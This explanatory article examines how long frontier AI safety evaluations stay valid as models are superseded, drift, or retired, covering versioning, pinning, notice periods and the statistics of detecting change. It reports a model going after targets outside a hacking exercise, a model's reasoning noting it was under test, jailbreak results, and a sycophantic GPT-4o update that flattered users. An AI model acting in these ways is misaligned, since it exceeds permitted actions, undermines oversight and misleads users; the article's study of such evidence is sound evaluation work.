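# Frontier AI release intervals and how long safety evaluations stay valid

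## What a safety evaluation describes and how it can stop applying

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests for serious harm: whether the model can help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its protections hold under attack. Developers run most of these tests, usually before a release, and outside organisations run some. The results go into a published report. But the developer replaces its leading model every few weeks or months, and may adjust the model in service between releases. Anyone who relies on the report, such as a regulator, a hospital or a company building a product, therefore has to ask whether it applies to the model now in use.

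In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a language model named Heron 2 in March and publishes a report with two safety test results. The model scored 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer had decided beforehand that at 60% it would treat the model as able to help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. In the second test, hired attackers made 100 attempts to get such help from the finished product, and its protections stopped 97. A pharmacy chain builds a customer assistant on Heron 2 and keeps the report on file. In September, an auditor asks whether the report still covers the assistant.

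### What the testers had in front of them

At the centre of any model is a file of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step. A checkpoint is the saved weights at one point in that training. Developers save many checkpoints, and the one that testers receive may be earlier than the one that customers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has an example. Specialists in biology tried to draw dangerous help out of Mythos 5.1, an exercise known as red teaming, but they generally worked with an earlier "helpful-only" checkpoint, a version without safeguards, because refusals would have pulled the scores down. Anthropic ran its automated tests for the more serious of two biological danger thresholds on the final version. (The card uses the word "snapshot" for these training checkpoints. To a customer a snapshot is something else: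 a released version with a fixed identifier, which the provider says will not change.)

A safety score can depend heavily on the system prompt as well as the weights. The system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before anything the user types. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of several models in realistic office software, which counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them in 18.8% of cases without a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, and in 8.0% with one. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. This kind of instruction more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's, so evaluators can't assume that a prompt will help the next model as much as it helped the last.

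A safety evaluation also describes the model's tools, such as web search or a code interpreter, and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tasks, passes results back and may split the work among several copies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends evaluating the model, prompt and scaffold together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that access to search changes a model's output, and recommends testing the product people use as well as the API, the interface through which other software reaches the model.

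The reasoning budget, which sets how much intermediate working a model may write before it answers, can also change a result. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra and found that the model's working mentioned being under test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

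A request may be routed to a different model from the one it names. Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that flag dangerous topics, and its own apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which some prompts were refused or were answered by Opus. A score that mixes the two models' answers doesn't measure either model on its own.

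Classifiers are part of the outermost layer, the safeguards, along with access controls and monitoring. Safeguards can differ while the weights stay identical. Anthropic offers one set of weights as Fable 5.1, with strict blocks on risky biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, with looser blocks for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A measurement of what the weights can do on Mythos therefore also applies to Fable, but how often a user gets dangerous help has to be measured separately for each.

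The system is all of these parts together. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) also includes the data and outside environments an AI agent can reach and the actions it has permission to take. By that definition, the pharmacies' assistant was always a different system from the one in the March report, because the chain wrote its own system prompt and connected its own customer records. How much that difference matters depends on the kind of test.

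### Tests of capability, of behaviour and of safeguards

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most safety evaluations into tests of capabilities (what a model can do) and tests of propensities (how it tends to behave). It counts tests of a model's guardrails as capability tests, but they are better treated separately because they need the opposite set-up.

A capability test is meant to measure the most a model can do. Testers remove whatever would hide the model's abilities and use prompting, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) to bring them out, a process called elicitation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can reach only the commercial product may mistake its guardrails for the limits of the model. Refusals alone can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI gave Astra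 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat, with an expert baseline of 80% as the warning level. Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The company still calls its capability results a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might bring out more.

The safety margin is the distance between a measured capability and the level at which the safety conclusion would no longer hold. Heron 2's margin is 20 points.

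A test of behavioural tendencies estimates how often a model does something unwanted in a particular set of situations, and the rate may not hold in others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Many behavioural tests are also deliberately hard. OpenAI builds some of its tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such rates are useful for comparing two models on the same test, but they are a poor guide to what a customer will see.

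A safeguard test checks whether the protections stop a determined user, so it has to be run with the protections on, in the version that users face. The result depends on the attackers' skill and patience as much as on the defence. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, a jailbreak being a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. This finding covers only the searching done up to a certain date. The set-up also affects the result. OpenAI's main jailbreak figures for Astra come from attacks on the model without the classifiers that run in production, so they measure one layer of the defence.

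### System cards, safety cases and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes about one model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. It records the results for a particular version in particular configurations, and the company's decision to release the model based on them. OpenAI says the values it publishes at launch reflect the versions it evaluated at the time, and that when a later card includes an older model for comparison, the figures may come from a later version of that model. OpenAI also revised the health scores in the Astra card nineteen days after publishing it because the first run was misconfigured. A reader who cites a system card should note which revision they used.

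A safety case goes further than an evaluation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition from safety engineering, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides this into argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective has to be an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and showing that the developer ran the latest tests is not sufficient. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument is valid. It is the most useful part for someone with an ageing safety case, because they can use it as a list of things to check. Safety engineers also keep the case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

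Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each covers all the company's models as of a stated date. The August 2026 report covers them only up to July 15, so Anthropic used the September system card to explain how Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the assessment.

### Three ways a result stops applying

The simplest case is supersession, when the developer releases a successor in the same model line. Suppose Heron 3 comes out in June and the pharmacies' software moves to it. The March report now describes a model that answers none of their customers. The 20-point margin can't be assumed to hold for Heron 3, because the report contains nothing about how much the new model differs from Heron 2. Supersession does not in itself withdraw the older model. If the pharmacies keep requesting and receiving Heron 2, the findings still describe the model they use, but no longer support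 claims about the developer's current best model. The pharmacies can keep using Heron 2 until its retirement, the date on which the provider stops serving it. The system card for Fable 5.1 has described a superseded model since November 9, 2026, when Anthropic announced Fable 5.2.

The behaviour of a model can also change while it is served under the same name, which is called drift. In a version of the example without Heron 3, the developer notices in May that its classifiers are blocking pharmacists' ordinary questions about overdoses, and loosens them. The 40% still applies because the weights haven't changed, but the 97 in 100 no longer does because it was measured with the old classifiers.

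In August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but kept its bar on dual-use work such as virology. Quite possibly no more dangerous help gets through than before, but tests from the June launch can't be used to confirm that because they measured the old blocks. A new system prompt, a new routing rule or new weights under the same model name would cause the same problem, and users might not notice the change.

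The third way an evaluation can stop applying requires no change to the model. Heron 2 answers in September exactly as it did in March, but in August a university group gives it better tools and a better prompt, and it scores 63% on the same laboratory test. The margin is gone, and it was always smaller than it appeared. Attackers also learn, so a jailbreak posted in July may get past protections that stopped 97 of 100 attempts in the spring.

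Developers revise the tests themselves. Anthropic recently updated a test of virology knowledge so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version; on the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful, which seems fair for differences of this size, but they reverse the order of the two models. The company also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades screening, because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work biologically. Assessments can also change as developers learn more about how models behave. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents during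 cybersecurity evaluations.

### Why the result stays true while the claims shrink

None of this makes the March report false. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, an audit of 40 published studies, contrasts two ways of writing up one finding. That GPT-4o scored 68% when someone queried it in September 2024 is a dated observation, and no later release can undo it. "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim in the present tense about a population that keeps changing. In Iacono's account the dated result remains evidence about the system that researchers tested, and what can shrink is the scope of inference. (A misconfigured test is a different matter. Its result was wrong on the day, and the remedy is a correction.)

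It helps to write the inference out. A complete result has the form: this checkpoint, in this configuration, under this test method, on this date, scored so much. To get from there to a claim that the model now in service is safe in some respect, a reader needs three more premises:

1. The served model has the same weights as the tested one.
2. Nothing in the configuration has changed in a way that matters to the claim.
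3. The test method still brings out as much as a capable user could bring out today.

Supersession removes the first premise for anyone who has moved to the successor, drift removes the first or the second, and better tests and attacks remove the third. Losing a premise leaves the claim without support until someone supplies new evidence, but it does not show that the model is dangerous, and the new evidence may be reassuring.

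An evaluation has no single expiry date because its claims depend on different premises. The shelf life of a result is how long it supports a stated claim about the model now in service, and results in the same report can have very different shelf lives. When the developer loosens Heron 2's classifiers, the report no longer supports the claim that the model's protections stop most attacks, but it still supports the claim that the weights fall short of the danger level. The university group's experiment in August removes support for the second claim but not the first. The auditor's question about whether the report "still covers" the assistant can't be answered until she says which claim she means.

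Even a dated result is less useful once nobody can repeat it. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators need continued access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that they can independently replicate earlier runs. Without that access, anyone who doubts the 40% figure can consult only the developer's record of it.

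## Identifying the tested version, pinning it and preparing for its retirement

The auditor can't compare the pharmacies' assistant with the March report until she knows which Heron 2 the testers used. "Heron 2" could mean a product that customers talk to, a family of related models or one released version. She needs the snapshot identifier, the exact string that software sends to request one released version. In Iacono's audit, only 7 of 40 studies included an identifier that precise. She also has to check that the identifier isn't an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot at any time.

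Product names are the least informative way to identify the tested version. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May 2025, and according to 9to5Google (2025) the Gemini app did not indicate the change. Someone who tested the app before and after the update could have recorded the same name for two versions. Companies also retire models from products and APIs at different times. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with no change in the API. GPT-4o's API snapshots remain available until January 14, 2027, so a study done through the API can be repeated for eleven months longer than one done in ChatGPT.

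Even a precise identifier may refer to a model that the testers never saw. For Claude Mythos 5, as for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint in its biology and chemistry red teaming, according to the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company did not directly compare that checkpoint with the final version, but expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible for checkpoints of one model, but anyone who applies the red team's findings to the released model is relying on that expectation.

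### How the three providers name versions

Anthropic changed how it names model versions in 2026. Its older identifiers end in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot. Anthropic's 2025 *Models overview* stated that such aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Identifiers from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards have no date, but *Model IDs and versioning* describes each one as a fixed snapshot whose weights and configuration Anthropic does not update. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is therefore a snapshot, although its name has the same form as the alias `claude-sonnet-4-5`.

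OpenAI's newer model names also lack dates. OpenAI lists `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` beside the plain `gpt-5.5`, but only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* says that snapshots let customers lock in a version, but lists only `gpt-5.6-sol` under "snapshots and aliases". A customer can't tell from that name whether OpenAI could later point it at different weights, so an evaluator whose result depends on this should ask OpenAI in writing.

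Some OpenAI names refer to a level of access. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 introduces `daybreak-red-latest` and `daybreak-blue-latest` alongside two access tiers for approved cybersecurity defenders. The Blue tier gives them general-purpose models "such as GPT-5.6 Sol". A test report that gave only the tier's name would not identify the model tested.

Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It recommends a specific stable model for most production software, but says only that stable models "usually don't change". A name ending in `latest` is an alias, and Google emails customers two weeks before switching it to another model. In January 2026, Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May it switched the name to Gemini 3.5 Flash. On Google Cloud, the company's platform for business customers, a name without `latest`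 can also be an alias. Google lists `gemini-2.0-flash` as a name that updates automatically and `gemini-2.0-flash-001` as the version behind it.

### What a pinned name leaves free to change

Pinning means requesting a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, which at best fixes only the weights. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each next word from the model's output) can all change while the identifier stays the same. It expects these updates to cause only occasional, minor differences. That may be true of ordinary answers, but a small adjustment to a classifier can greatly change the result of a safeguard evaluation.

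Fable 5 shows how much can depend on the surrounding software. Like their successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to everyone with new classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and frontier AI development. When a classifier flags a request, the web, desktop and mobile apps pass it to the most recent Claude Opus model and show the user which model that was. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but a developer can opt in to the same fallback, in which case the response records the switch.

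Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests. Anyone who tests Fable 5 should therefore record which model answered each request.

Anthropic published the system card on June 9 and revised it on June 11, because it had changed the safeguard on frontier AI development to send flagged requests to an Opus model. The identifier `claude-fable-5` stayed the same. The fallback can also change even if Fable does not, because the rule refers to the "most recent" Opus. That was Opus 4.8 at launch, but Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so under the June rule flagged requests would now go to Opus 5.5.

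Pinning a model version does not pin the system prompt either. Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product. A company that builds on the API writes its own system prompt, so it could pin the exact model Anthropic tested and still lack the fix.

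Repeating a test also requires the old settings and tools. Many evaluators set the temperature parameter to zero to make a model's answers less random. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that includes this parameter. Earlier API versions accept it for older models, so a tester repeating an old run may have to pin the API version too. For tests of agents, the tools matter as much. In September 2026 Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent with different built-in tools for editing and searching files, and scheduled the old version to shut down eighteen days later. OpenAI made its hosted evaluation service read-only and scheduled it to shut down on November 30, 2026. Evaluators who keep their test software only on a provider's platform can therefore lose it while the model is still available.

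### How long a pinned result can be rechecked

Pinning works only until retirement. The providers' minimum notice periods are:

| Provider | Kind of model or name | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | At least 60 days |
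| Google, Gemini API | Previews | At least 2 weeks |
| Google, Gemini API | Aliases ending in `latest` | 2 weeks before a switch |
| Google Cloud | Stable models | Google announces the date once the next stable version is out |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. It has also departed from the general rule in practice, giving six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic's notice periods have shrunk to the minimum. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 each got about six months in 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days.

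The lifetimes below run from release to retirement for the Gemini models. For the other models, they start at the date in the identifier, which can be slightly earlier than the release.

| Version | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 676 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | June 15, 2026 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
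| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 (scheduled) | 891 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 | May 24, 2024 | May 24, 2025 | 365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash 001 | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 481 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 18, 2025 | March 9, 2026 | 111 |
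| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 (rerouted) | 56 |

The time left for rechecking a published result is the model's lifetime minus the days between release and publication. If an outside laboratory published its findings 120 days after a model's release, other researchers would have had 245 days to repeat the work on Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash would already have been unavailable under that name for 64 days.

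For a model still in service, a researcher has to rely on the provider's commitments to know how long it will stay available. Anthropic lists a tentative retirement date for Fable 5 of no sooner than June 9, 2027, which is 186 days from December 5, 2026. The equivalent date for Claude Haiku 4.5, October 15, 2026, has passed and the model is still active, so a researcher can count on only the 60 days that would follow a retirement notice. In general, a model is assured to stay available until the earliest retirement date the provider has given or the end of a notice period starting today, whichever is later.

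Outsiders may have less time than that. On Google Cloud, Google blocks new access to a stable model one month before retiring it. In September 2026 Google also restricted the Gemini 2.5 models on its API to customers who had actively used them before. Google has not deprecated the models there and still serves them, but an independent evaluator who hasn't used them before can't access them to check someone else's result.

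The retirement date also depends on the platform. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for reaching other companies' models, sets its own retirement dates for Claude. In a question on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer points out that Google listed no shutdown date for the model on the Gemini API but October 20, 2026 on Google Cloud. If a report names the model but not the platform, readers can't be sure when the model will be retired. Google has also postponed a retirement, moving Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

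### Versions that changed or disappeared early

A model identifier that includes a date can still point to different versions over time. On April 4, 2025, Google released a preview called `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`. On May 6 it released a newer preview and announced that the older name would automatically point to it. On June 26 it redirected both names to the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software that kept requesting the March name would have received three different versions within twelve weeks. A researcher who logged only the requested name would have had no sign of the change and might have attributed a shift in scores to chance.

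Google had labelled that model a preview and had not promised to keep it fixed. Previews can still be the main way to reach a leading model, as with Gemini 3 Pro. Google announced on February 26, 2026 that it would shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on March 9, and afterwards redirected the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer objected that this notice, which was eleven days, was shorter than the two weeks Google promises. Another developer found the successor much worse at writing, especially humour, so the two models were not interchangeable for every purpose.

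Google has since done the same thing with models it had declared ready for general use. On October 8, 2026, it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash and began sending requests for them to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. This is worse than the 2025 case because customers who had followed Google's advice to use a specific stable model were redirected anyway. Anthropic's API returns an error when someone requests a retired model. The error interrupts the customer's service, but it prevents anyone from publishing one model's results under another's name.

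On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users that access to Codex, its early line of code-writing models, would end on March 23. Published research relied on these models, and after researchers objected, OpenAI kept them available through its researcher access programme. The weights had not changed, so the published results still described the right model, but for a few days it looked as though no outsider would be able to repeat them.

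Access can also lapse temporarily. Iacono notes that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, about three weeks after its launch. An evaluator with a fixed schedule would have lost part of those weeks even if she had pinned the model.

### Preserved weights, open weights and old flaws

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers doing ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving model weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. With the weights preserved, Anthropic could still test Claude Opus 4 if a dispute arose in 2029 over what the model could do. Outsiders could run the test only if the company agreed. The continued access that Charnock and colleagues ask for would let outsiders run such tests, but Anthropic has set no date for providing anything like it. Repeating a safeguard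 test would require, besides the weights, the classifiers, routing rules and system prompt used at the time.

In certain cases, OpenAI lets developers keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated computing capacity. This could suit a company whose product depends on one version, but developers must negotiate it with the sales team, so an academic group can't plan a replication around it.

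Open weights solve the problem of access. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Google did with Gemma 4 in April 2026, anyone can download and keep them, so no notice period applies. They can also publish the file's checksum, a short string computed from its contents that changes if the file does, so that later researchers can confirm they have the same weights. Those researchers still have to reproduce the rest of the set-up. This is easiest if they run the model themselves, because companies that host open models may compress the weights or use different serving software.

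But permanent copies also preserve a model's flaws, which is the main objection to pinning in general. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe retirement as making way for safer models as well as more capable ones. A customer who pins an old version keeps its known flaws, and a developer can't recall open weights at all. With a closed model, the provider can at least protect customers who haven't moved to a newer version by tightening the classifiers around the pinned one, although such changes shorten the time a safeguard test stays valid.

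The objection is a good argument against staying on an old version indefinitely, but a much weaker one for using an alias. New models bring new flaws, as Anthropic's own finding about suicide and self-harm conversations shows, and customers who follow an alias get those flaws before they can test for them. Pinning lets customers choose when to switch. The sensible policy for the pharmacies is to pin Heron 2, set their own deadline for leaving it, and move sooner if someone finds a serious flaw that a prompt or filter can't contain.

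They should prepare while the provider still serves the model. Iacono recommends recording the exact snapshot, the access route and region, the test dates, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the reasoning effort and the tools. The cases above suggest also recording the API version and, if the provider reveals it, the model that answered each request. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching, and the same approach works for safety tests. During the notice period, the pharmacies or an evaluator working for them can run the laboratory test and the jailbreak attempts on Heron 2 and its successor in the same weeks, with the same software. If they wait until Heron 2 is gone, they will have only its old score for comparison and won't be able to separate differences between the models from the effects of changes in the test.

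## Testing whether a model has changed under the same name

Suppose the pharmacies pinned Heron 2 and logged the same identifier every day from March to September. As Google's redirects show, this doesn't prove that the same model answered throughout. The auditor can't inspect the weights or the classifiers, so she has to resend prompts from March and compare the new answers with the old ones. Because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, she needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

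### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions

In the best-known comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They used the API with the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. The tasks included arithmetic, programming, medical exam questions and requests that a model should refuse.

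The headlines came from a test on prime numbers. In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8% (Fortune, 2023).

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes that were not small. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases, neither version did the divisions needed to check. The programming test had the same problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started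 adding formatting marks around its code, and the original researchers had not checked whether the code inside them was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's general objection was that people had mistaken changed behaviour for lost capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to repeat regularly. After fine-tuning, a model may stop showing an ability with one prompt but still show it with another.

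Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023 and added 500 composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The March version was right on 97.6% of the primes and about 70% of the composites. The June version was right on 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites, so its overall score was about what a model would get by answering "composite" every time. The March version did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random and more than half of such numbers are even. The revision also reversed the programming result. With the extra text removed from both versions' answers, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

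The criticism does not refute the finding that behaviour changed. GPT-4's average answer to the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this and agree that such changes can break software built on a model. Their objection also weakens the paper's safety results little, because a refusal test is supposed to measure behaviour. Of 100 requests that the models should have refused, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, it answered 78 and 31. Anyone who relied on the March results in June would have overestimated how easy GPT-4 was to misuse.

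Between March and June, GPT-3.5 changed its answers to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. To measure how much the answers varied by chance, the researchers ran each version twice. The two runs disagreed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

However, the March and June versions were separate dated snapshots, and OpenAI offered both. The study therefore did not show that OpenAI changed a model under a fixed name. Only customers using an alias could have experienced the difference as drift.

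### Changes that reached users of live services

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, and the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

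The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and did not proactively announce it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had learned of the problem from user feedback and its own monitoring, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread user reports before the rollback. The update was live for about five days in a product with 500 million weekly users.

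OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the user data. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

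Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025 without any new training. Anthropic attributed the decline solely to infrastructure bugs, in a report quoted by InfoQ (2025). A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A misconfigured server corrupted the output of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and of Sonnet 4 until September 2. A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Users complained, but the symptoms differed between platforms and pointed to no single cause. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that it took too long to notice the problems. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the weights did not cause the problems.

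A comparable case followed in 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes that together lasted from March 4 to April 20:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It told users about the change, and reversed it on April 7 after they complained.
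- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming. It removed the instruction four days later.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. Human and automated code review and several kinds of software test had failed to catch the deletion bug. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the shorter answers, but a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks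 of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the weights nor the API had changed.

System prompts have also changed without the developer's approval. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

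An outsider testing through the API could have caught Anthropic's 2025 faults, but not the Claude Code changes, which affected only products built on the API. OpenAI's account likewise describes the sycophantic update as a change to ChatGPT. The auditor should therefore send her prompts through the pharmacies' finished assistant. If she also has API access to Heron 2, she can run the same prompts there to see whether a difference comes from the model or from the software around it.

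### How many prompts a comparison needs

The most direct test compares one rate, such as the share of dangerous requests that the assistant refuses, on two dates. It has four steps:

1. Fix the prompts, the settings and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal.
2. Collect enough answers on the first date to measure the rate, and do the same on the second date.
3. Apply a two-sample test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. Conclude that the rate has changed if this probability is below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 5%.
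4. If there will be more than one check, make the threshold stricter, because every check is another chance of a false alarm.

The number of answers depends on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. Suppose Heron 2 refused 95% of the requests in March and she wants to know if the rate has fallen to 90%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The standard approximation for the number of prompts on each date is:

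n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025, so the test needs about 430 prompts on each date.

The required sample size grows quickly as failures become rarer. The table shows the sample size needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate at the same significance level and power.

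| Failure rate on the first date | Failure rate on the second date | Prompts on each date |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

In each row, the tester can expect between 20 and 25 failures on the first date and twice as many on the second. Telling a doubling from chance takes roughly that many failures, so testing for a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts.

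By this standard, the March report's jailbreak test, in which 3 of 100 attempts succeeded, was small. If the success rate has doubled to 6% when the auditor repeats the test, she has less than a one in five chance of getting a significant result. She would need about 750 attempts on each date to have an 80% chance. With only 100, she can count on detecting a rise to about 14 successes, but not a much smaller one. The 2023 study had the same limitation. GPT-4's drop from 21 answered requests to 5 is far too large to blame on chance, but GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

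A fault that affects only some requests is even harder to detect. If refusals fall from 95% to 90% on one badly configured group of servers that handles 16% of requests (the share in Anthropic's worst hour), the overall rate falls only to 94.2%. Detecting that drop takes about 12,500 prompts on each date.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent. If the auditor sends the same prompts on both dates and most get the same verdict each time, she may need fewer answers with a paired test, which uses only the prompts whose verdict changed. She could also reach 430 answers by sending 43 prompts ten times each, but she would learn about those 43 requests and much less about dangerous requests in general.

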